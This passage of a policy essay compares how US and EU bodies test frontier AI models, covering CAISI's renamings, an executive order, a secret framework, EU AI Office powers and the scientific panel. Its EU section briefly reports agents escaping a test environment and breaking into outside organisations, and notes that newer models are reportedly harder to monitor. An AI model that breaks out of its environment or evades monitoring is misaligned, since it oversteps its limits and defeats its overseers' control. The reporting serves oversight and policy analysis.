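Most of the leading developers are American, so the US government has power over them that the British government lacks. The federal centre that tests their models has almost none of that power. It cannot demand a model or stop a release, and its budget is about $10 million a year. During 2026, White House officials became more involved in running the centre and told it to stop publishing reports. A testing body can lose its independence to politicians as well as to companies, and when a report goes unpublished, outsiders may struggle to tell which of them was responsible.

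### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration placed its AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards and does not regulate companies. The institute reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

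In June 2025 NIST (2025) reported that Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, would turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would serve as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research on commercial AI. The Department of Commerce also gave it the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A body that tests American models and is also supposed to defend their makers abroad has a reason to be careful about any finding that a European regulator might quote.

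On 5 May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the president's AI Action Plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings, where officials can compare a model's answers with secret knowledge about weapons.

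This is good access for a voluntary system. But NIST's announcement does not mention a minimum testing period or a right to publish, and it describes the improvements developers make after testing as voluntary. Outsiders cannot easily check what the renegotiation changed. In August 2026 Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Lutnick to explain reports that the centre had removed documents about its agreements.

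By October the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, reports that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. The first renaming dropped "safety", and the second put "innovation" before "standards".

### The promises of 2023

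Before the institute existed, the White House relied on voluntary commitments from AI companies. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made eight commitments on the safety and security of their models. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to let insiders and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), to share information about risks, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft.

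In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how far the 16 companies had kept these promises. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company limits access to its weights to the staff who need it. They then searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and awarded a point only where they found enough evidence. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The weakest area was security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

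A zero means the researchers found no public proof that the company kept its promise, though it may have done so. This matters most for weight security, because a careful company has good reason not to describe its defences. Some of the low scorers hardly train models of their own, and Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The scores therefore measure disclosure better than conduct. None of the 30 indicators specifically measures whether a company gave a government tester its model before release.

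Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on the design of the commitments. The wording was often vague, and the White House set up no way to monitor what companies did. The Trump administration agreed a new voluntary pact with developers in September 2026, but by early November it had not said how it would monitor them, ABC News reported.

### What Executive Order 14409 asks of developers

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had powerful hacking abilities. The White House prepared an executive order in response and invited AI executives to the signing in late May, then abruptly postponed it, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before others received it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security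 Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order Trump signed on 2 June allowed up to 30 days.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, describes a voluntary process. A developer with a new model can ask the government whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials measure the model's hacking abilities with a classified set of tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, decides whether the model crosses a classified threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, and they use their early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

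The 30 days end when the model is released to trusted partners, which may be well before the public launch. They are a maximum, so a developer who offered two days would still comply with the order. The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model would not be covered just because it could help someone make a biological weapon. The order does not specify what must happen if the government dislikes what it finds, and it states that it creates no licence or compulsory approval for new models.

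CAISI does not appear in the order. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST, while the NSA makes the main decision. The Wall Street Journal reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and judges which models cross it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes adding federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, because nobody can judge whether a company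 deserved its early access or was unfairly left out.

### A framework only the participants have read

The White House said on 3 August that it had met the 60-day deadline for turning the order into a working framework, but it would not disclose the contents. The tests and the threshold are classified, but Constantin (2026) points out in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework itself is not. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast" the contents "to everyone".

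The order and press reports make some of the framework's scope clear. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes cybersecurity tests that measure what a model could do in an attack. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the framework should set out the rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property that apply while the government has a model, and identify the trusted partners. In *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way.

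Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the text, but Semafor's sources said that these companies had not seen details before a briefing on 4 August. Both reports could be right if the final version differed from the draft. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), Nvidia staff also took part in the meetings that day, and companies that were not invited learned nothing about the contents.

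The text had not been published by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the text covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question mattered in practice because Britain's access to new American models had just been interrupted for at least 17 days.

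Critics from opposite political camps want the framework published. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that the public would not learn the evaluation criteria or the reasoning behind the results. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition of left and right was also demanding publication, and noted that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Companies that have read the rules can plan their launches around the 30 days and prepare their models for the process, while rivals that have not must decide whether to take part without knowing what they would be agreeing to. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that critics therefore fear Washington is giving some companies a head start.

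### Can a developer say no?

Testing is voluntary on paper, but *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Conner and published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that events in June made this doubtful. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from the public. Two weeks later OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and said that, at the government's request, it would first release the model only to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

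The Center for American Progress concedes that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate. One forced withdrawal and one request do not amount to a licensing law. The government might treat a refusal to take part in testing the same way, and although this is an inference, any developer considering refusal now has to allow for it. The administration was already in dispute with Anthropic, which it had labelled a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Export controls let the government act on a dangerous result, but they also let it punish a company for unrelated reasons. Without published rules, outsiders can't easily tell which it has done.

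The testing centre has none of this power. If a developer gives CAISI a weak version of a model or too little time, the centre has to persuade someone higher up to act.

### Money, directors and silence

The centre's allocation is $10 million a year, the same as in 2024, although it now has agreements with five developers instead of two. ABC News puts this at about an eighth of AISI's annual budget, which would therefore be about $80 million. The money comes from the government, so no developer can threaten to withdraw it.

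The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher. He started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic. A Commerce Department official gave a milder account to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, saying the department had decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still completing the hiring formalities.

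It is reasonable to worry about the revolving door when a director has worked at two of the companies the centre tests. The usual remedy is to keep that person out of decisions about former employers. But if the Post's account is right, the objection was to a company the administration was fighting, and the centre lost someone who knew from experience how two leading developers work.

Chris Fall, who took the job instead, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In early November the centre still had no permanent director, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, was doing the job alongside his own. An acting director has little protection if he publishes something that officials dislike.

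The centre was publishing very little by then. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including White House national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the executive order. Gizmodo's summary links the instruction to growing worry that people would use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

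Despite the pause, the centre and AISI published a joint preliminary assessment in July of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. But Khanna complained in August that the centre had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, work that the administration's own AI Action Plan had called for. In November ABC News said the centre had stopped publishing its research.

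Its reporting lines changed too. The administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to a report by the news site The Information relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A Commerce official said Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre. Two former government officials then told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices.

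Cairncross's office had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI. One official therefore influenced which governments saw the models, what the American testers published and whom some of them reported to. There may be good security reasons for each decision. But when the reporting line is informal, Congress may have no written instruction to ask for if a finding changes or disappears.

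### Why OpenAI wants a stronger examiner

On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal law. It asks Congress to make CAISI permanent, fund it properly and let it hire quickly at competitive pay. Once the centre had enough expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before release. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) points out that OpenAI wanted a civilian body in charge, whereas the White House had chosen the NSA.

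OpenAI's proposal may be sincere, since a company that simply wanted to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to ask for compulsory tests and more money for the testers. OpenAI also proposes that developers publish the evaluation findings and their response, pay for yearly independent audits and face penalties if they break the rules on safety and reporting. The centre has no comparable powers today, and the public would gain from them whatever the company's motive.

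But the proposal also limits what the centre could do to OpenAI. The centre could recommend changes to a model but could not block its release. If it missed a legal deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Federal law would also override state laws on the same risks. If Congress passed all of this but kept the budget at $10 million, the centre would miss deadlines, developers would release untested models, and states could no longer fill the gap with their own rules. OpenAI says that funding should come before new duties, but Congress can cut a budget much more easily than it can repeal a law.

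Eight days later Anthropic proposed a system in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's close reading of OpenAI's plan. A leading developer could therefore support blocking powers, and OpenAI chose not to. OpenAI's motives would become clearer if Congress proposed a bill to fund the centre that either left state law in place or let the centre block releases. If OpenAI lobbied against such a bill, the less generous interpretation of its motives would look much stronger.

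### Capture or political direction?

Political direction, unlike regulatory capture, comes from elected leaders or their appointees, who decide for their own reasons what a technical body tests, finds or publishes. Much of this is proper, because the president is elected and NIST's staff are not. A president may reasonably tell the centre to study hacking before biology, for example. But political direction undermines the tests when officials can alter or withhold a result to avoid embarrassing someone.

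The two can also combine, since a company that cannot sway the testers may be able to sway the president. According to ABC News, some critics of the centre's new arrangement fear that the White House will have findings softened for the industry's benefit. Several kinds of evidence would help tell the two apart.

| Evidence | Suggests capture by industry | Suggests political direction |
|---|---|---|
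| Emails and meeting records | A developer asked for the decision before officials proposed it | Officials made the decision and developers learned of it later |
| Winners and losers | Developers gain whatever their relations with the president | Allies of the administration gain and companies in dispute with it lose |
| Changes between draft and final reports | Officials cut findings that would hurt sales | Officials cut findings that would embarrass the government or disturb its diplomacy |
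| Response to objections | Officials give way when developers object | Officials go ahead anyway |

Little of this evidence is public. The best sign of industry influence is that the review period was cut from 90 days to 30 after some in the industry had pushed for a shorter one. But they had wanted 14 days, and a shorter review is not necessarily worse if the testers can finish in time.

The other decisions look more like political direction. The administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and delayed a product OpenAI was ready to launch, which a government controlled by the companies would be unlikely to do. It told CAISI to stop publishing around the time OpenAI was asking for a stronger CAISI. Ending the reports on Chinese propaganda is hard to explain as a favour to American developers, since those reports could only have embarrassed their competitors.

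Rivalry between departments may also explain part of it. The Journal described the executive order as a win for Cairncross and for the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Security is another possible motive, because a detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help an attacker. But officials could have removed the dangerous details, and security does not explain the silence on propaganda.

The secret framework, the hardest case, favours large, established developers over newcomers, much as the licences in Stigler's examples favoured established airlines and truckers. That is a reason for suspicion, but Carpenter and Moss would also want proof that the industry had brought it about. The comments that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made on the draft would be a good place to look. A request that the White House keep the text from competitors would be strong evidence of capture. If the companies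 asked for publication and officials refused, the advantage would be a side effect of government secrecy.

### What closeness to the president could bring

ABC News reports that supporters of the move towards the White House argue it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI. They have a point, because if the centre found that a new model could break into the systems that run a power grid, it would have to tell someone able to delay the release. In June the White House persuaded OpenAI to limit a launch, which nobody at NIST has the authority to demand.

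AISI's move closer to the head of government offers some support for the argument, since the prime minister took up its directors' warning the day after they wrote to him. But he also published their letter, so anyone could compare it with what he said. In Washington, the president's advisers told the centre to stop publishing before it moved closer to them, and the public has no equivalent way to check what they do with its advice.

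The promised money had not arrived by November, about seven months after Lutnick brought in the two White House officials. That is a short time in American budgeting, where Congress controls spending, so the money may still come. The authority is also fragile. In October Trump named four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, which has no basis in statute (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). He or a later president could therefore dissolve it as easily as he created it.

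Congress could require the centre to brief the White House on urgent results but leave the decision to publish with a director whom officials could not dismiss at will. This would give the centre access to the president without giving his advisers control of its findings. OpenAI's proposal calls for a permanent centre whose director reports to a member of the cabinet, but it does not include protection against dismissal.

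## The European Union: access required by law

A developer can legally refuse a British or American safety test, but in the European Union the same refusal could bring a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, the power to question developers, examine their models and demand changes. The Commission's AI Office does this work. Its powers over the makers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. By early December it had publicly used only the mildest of them, sending written questions.

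### Which models and which powers

The Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it is based. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time. The Act presumes this risk once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the Commission can designate other models. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* mentions chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. This list is much broader than the American executive order, which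 covers only hacking.

The main powers are in *Article 91* (information), *Article 92* (evaluations), *Article 93* (measures) and *Article 101* (fines), and the Commission publishes the current text of each. Developers' duties began a year before these powers did. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that during that year the Office could deal with developers only informally.

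A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus changed other parts of the Act in 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 and added bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Commission's text marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and none of the four articles has such marks.

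### One request, from first letter to fine

Suppose an American company with a turnover of €20 billion sells a frontier model in Europe, and the AI Office doubts that its safeguards against biological misuse work. The Office can first discuss the problem with the company in a "structured dialogue", or go straight to a written request under Article 91. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what information the Commission wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The company replies with test scores showing that the finished product refuses harmful requests, but leaves out what the model can do without safeguards.

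Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate a model when the company's answers are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. The Office first consults the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then test the model itself, or the Commission can appoint outside experts to do so. If the evaluators need access, the Commission issues a decision that specifies what the company must provide and by when.

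Under the detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand any access that the company's own employees have. This can include the weights, the source code and the servers that host the model, as well as the ability to change the system's state as it runs. The Commission can set a minimum connection speed, so that a company can't provide a link too slow for thousands of test runs. It can also make the company switch off logging that would record what the testers did.

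On paper, the regulation gives the Commission a legal right to white-box access, which AISI has never had. It doesn't mention helpful-only versions of a model, but if the company's employees have one, the Commission can ask for it. If none exists, a tester with the weights could make one by fine-tuning. That takes expertise and enough compute, and the regulation doesn't specify who pays for either.

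Testers might, for example, get usable instructions from a model for making a pathogen more dangerous. Under Article 93, the Commission can request safeguards if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU. It can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the company offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter.

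If the company refuses, the Commission can open proceedings and send it preliminary findings. The company gets at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can see the evidence in the Commission's file, but only named outside lawyers and experts may read documents that contain other companies' secrets. The Commission can then fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, which for this company would be a limit of €600 million. The company could appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

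Refusing access is a separate ground for a fine, so the company would gain little by keeping testers out and then arguing that nobody had proved its model dangerous. In an emergency, if the Commission finds an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage, it can order interim measures that keep the model off the market, even before it opens proceedings. It has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each new request or formal step restarts that period, up to a normal limit of ten years.

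But the Commission does not have to take any of these steps. The Act sets no test that every frontier model must pass before release, and a bad evaluation result has no automatic consequence. None of the four articles obliges the Commission to publish what its testers find. The implementing regulation protects business secrets in some detail and binds outside experts to confidentiality, so the public may learn little about an evaluation that ends in a private agreement.

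### The first four months

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and asked companies with systemic-risk models additional questions about their safety duties. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that dozens of companies received requests.

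Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that some developers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). This may have been a sensible way to save time, but conversations lack the deadline and the penalty for misleading answers that come with a formal request. A developer that talks to officials often enough to avoid one is in much the same position as a developer that cooperates voluntarily with AISI.

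The next requests concerned real incidents. During tests in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By 9 October, the Commission had demanded information from both companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

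The companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The law clearly adds something here, because the companies could have ignored the same complaint from AISI without risking a fine.

In November the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. By 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes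 loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson, however, said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. No evaluation under Article 92 is publicly known.

The case may fail because the Act exempts research activities and the incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts have doubted that the Act reaches that far. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that the Act imposes some duties during development but that tools a company builds only for its own use remain largely outside any formal regime. AISI's directors worried about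 the same gap in their letter to the British prime minister. The Act might let officials see a model's weights once it is on sale, but give them no clear right to see the model while its developer is using it internally to write its successor's code.

### Does the Office have enough people?

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Next Web counted 36 people in the unit that would use the new powers. The two figures may refer to different dates or definitions, but both are well below AISI's more than 100 technical experts.

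The Commission has been trying to close the gap. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Commission was adding an enforcement team. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. In 2025 it invited bids for technical help with AI safety, with separate contracts for areas such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The contracts were worth about €9 million in total, roughly what the American testing centre receives in a year. Contractors can bring skills the Office lacks, but the people qualified for this work are often the ones developers hire to test their models.

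By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). In an open letter that Uuk summarises in the November issue, three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to check claims about evaluation results and the amount of compute a model had used.

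Strong legal powers therefore do not rule out information capture. Article 101 punishes misleading answers, but someone has to notice that they are misleading.

The Commission also depends on goodwill for access to models it hasn't formally demanded. Before the Commission's powers applied, OpenAI offered it access to OpenAI's newest model, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage, according to Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*. Anthropic did offer ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. A small team has good reason to prefer such offers to a contested legal decision, which may take months and end up in court.

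### What the scientific panel can do

In June 2026 the European Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve renewable two-year terms. Their main power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model may pose a systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of the members, or 31 if the panel is full, to vote for an alert. The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act or close the matter.

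The panel can question a developer only through the AI Office. The member leading a task needs the support of a third of the panel to ask the Office to send a request, and the Office can refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate. If the Office sends it, only that member and the colleagues assigned to the task see the answer.

Members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, which gives them some independence from officials who are reluctant to start a conflict. But the Commission pays them only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. An expert who suspects a problem the Office hasn't noticed must therefore investigate unpaid, without an automatic right to the evidence, and then persuade 30 colleagues. The European Commission says the panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents on 9 October 2026, but the Commission's page doesn't mention an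 alert.

### Conflicts of interest

The Commission applies different rules to panel members and to the experts it appoints to evaluate a particular model, although it can choose those experts from the panel.

| | Panel members | Experts appointed to evaluate a model |
|---|---|---|
| Ties during the work | No job with an AI provider, and no contract with one that could affect independence | Must remain independent of providers throughout |
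| Earlier ties | No job or contract with a provider when applying | Commission considers contracts over at least the previous 12 months, and any shared owners, managers, staff or resources |
| Declaration of interests | Compulsory and public | Compulsory |
| Challenge | The AI Office can dismiss a member who breaks the rules | The developer can object, and the Commission can end the appointment |

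The condition on applicants comes from the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025). An earlier draft of the panel's rules required experts to have no conflicts of interest. According to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025), the final version narrowed this to independence from model providers, though the text of the rules also covers providers of other AI systems. The narrower test makes it easier to recruit people who know the field. It also allows interests that a stricter rule would have excluded, such as shares in a developer, if the expert declares them and the Commission does not think they compromise the expert's impartiality.

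The panel's membership shows how small this field is. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton both used to work at OpenAI, and Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for leading developers before release. None of this breaks the rules, and a panel without such people would know much less about how developers test. Members' public declarations at least let outsiders see these connections. Members may not take instructions from anyone, and the AI Office must have procedures to manage conflicts of interest, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

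The rules are weakest on the jobs evaluators take afterwards. Neither regulation sets a waiting period before an evaluator can join the company whose model she has just examined. The 2026 regulation does require outside lawyers and experts who read the Commission's file on a developer's behalf to tell the Commission if they join that developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation. Extending this duty to the Commission's own evaluators would add little burden and wouldn't stop anyone from taking a job.

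### The Code's clause on outside evaluators

The Act requires developers to evaluate systemic-risk models but leaves the method largely open. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Developers don't have to sign it, but those that don't must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. The Commission must also consider commitments made in a code when it sets a fine.

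Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a developer agrees to have independent outside evaluators test its systemic-risk models, in addition to running its own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned and adequate security, and must agree to protect confidential information. The developer gives them suitable access, information and time. The chapter's usual benchmark for time is the 20 business days mentioned earlier.

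A developer can do without outside evaluators in two situations. One is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already been through the full risk assessment. This exemption spares developers from repeating the whole process for a minor update, and it should be hard to claim for a flagship much more capable than its predecessor. But the developer makes the comparison, using its own knowledge of both models.

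The other exception applies when the developer looks early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and fails to find any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Without this exception, a shortage of evaluators could delay a launch indefinitely. But the exception also gives developers less reason to offer attractive terms. If few qualified groups exist and the pay or access is poor, a failed search is weak evidence that no one could have done the work.

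Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the Code's signatories, according to Lawfare. Microsoft also signed, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused in July 2025, complaining of legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the Act. It still has to obey the Act, but it has made no promise about outside evaluators.

### Who shaped the Code?

A developer that can't lawfully refuse a test has more reason to influence the rules for what counts as an adequate test, so the drafting of the Code is a good place to look for capture. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting from autumn 2024, and nearly 1,000 participants could comment on successive drafts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the safety groups. He and two of the other experts, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung, now sit on the scientific panel.

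In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor corporate lobbying, complained that developers had privileged access. Developers met the experts in workshops of their own, while most other participants had to rely on written comments and large online meetings. The Commission had explained in its plan for the process that developers would have these workshops because they were the main companies the Code addressed, and it had promised to share minutes with the other participants.

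The Commission's reason is fair, since developers know best whether a proposed test is possible. But a civil society group that can only read the minutes can't answer a developer's technical objection while the experts are still considering it. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described a similar pattern, in which companies gain influence by supplying facts that others lack.

The drafts provide mixed evidence on whether this access changed the result. The first draft required signatories to assess large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. By the third draft, in March 2025, it was on a list of further risks to consider. The final chapter requires developers to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must still consider whether a model creates other systemic risks, including risks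 to fundamental rights.

The final text keeps the requirement for outside scrutiny but appears to narrow it. The March draft required independent assessments of systemic risk, including model evaluations, while the final text requires only independent model evaluations. An assessor with the wider task could also have judged whether the developer's safeguards and reasoning were adequate. Still, developers would have gained more if the clause had been removed, and the final version commits them to outside evaluation that had been entirely voluntary.

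By Carpenter and Moss's standard, none of this proves capture. Unequal access and a weaker passage are reasons to investigate, but the experts may have moved discrimination because they thought other parts of the Act dealt with it better. As with the secret American framework, the developers' comments on the drafts would be much better evidence. Meta's refusal to sign suggests at least one large developer did not get the text it wanted.

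### Does legal power move influence to the rules?

Requiring access by law probably does move the risk of capture to the rule-making to some extent, because the rules now matter more to the companies. But the EU's rules on access to models are a counterexample. The draft gave the Commission access to source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. The final regulation kept all three. If developers lobbied to remove them, they failed on the point that matters most to a tester.

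Developers may find it easier to influence how the Commission uses its discretion than to change the text of the law. They don't need to weaken Article 92 if officials never use it, and they can argue for delay each time the Commission decides whether to open or close a case. The Commission also wants AI investment in Europe, and Fortune described the enforcement team as part of a strategy that combines regulation with economic ambition. AISI has faced a similar mix of aims, but a lenient decision in Brussels can leave a legal duty unenforced.

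Influence could also matter in setting testing standards. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, pointed out that there were no standards for the quality of these evaluations, even though the phrasing of the questions can change the result substantially. They proposed that a vetted group of independent researchers, possibly within the scientific panel, write and update standards. Without such a group, the Office may have to judge a developer's tests by methods that developers established.

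## Nonprofit evaluators: METR's review of Anthropic and Epoch AI's FrontierMath

The EU's AI Office already buys some of the expertise it lacks from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether developers could lose control of their most capable AI agents. AISI also gives METR money. In the autumn of 2026 METR spent eleven weeks studying how Anthropic does its research, and Anthropic then removed most of the strongest evidence from what METR published. Two years earlier Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had built FrontierMath, a mathematics test for AI, with OpenAI's money. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that OpenAI had funded it. Both groups needed outside help, METR to get data that only Anthropic had and Epoch AI to pay for the problems.

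### What METR saw inside Anthropic

METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The answer affects how much warning governments get, because a company that uses its models to help build the next generation may finish it before outsiders have finished testing the last one. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the review took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October and included about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees.

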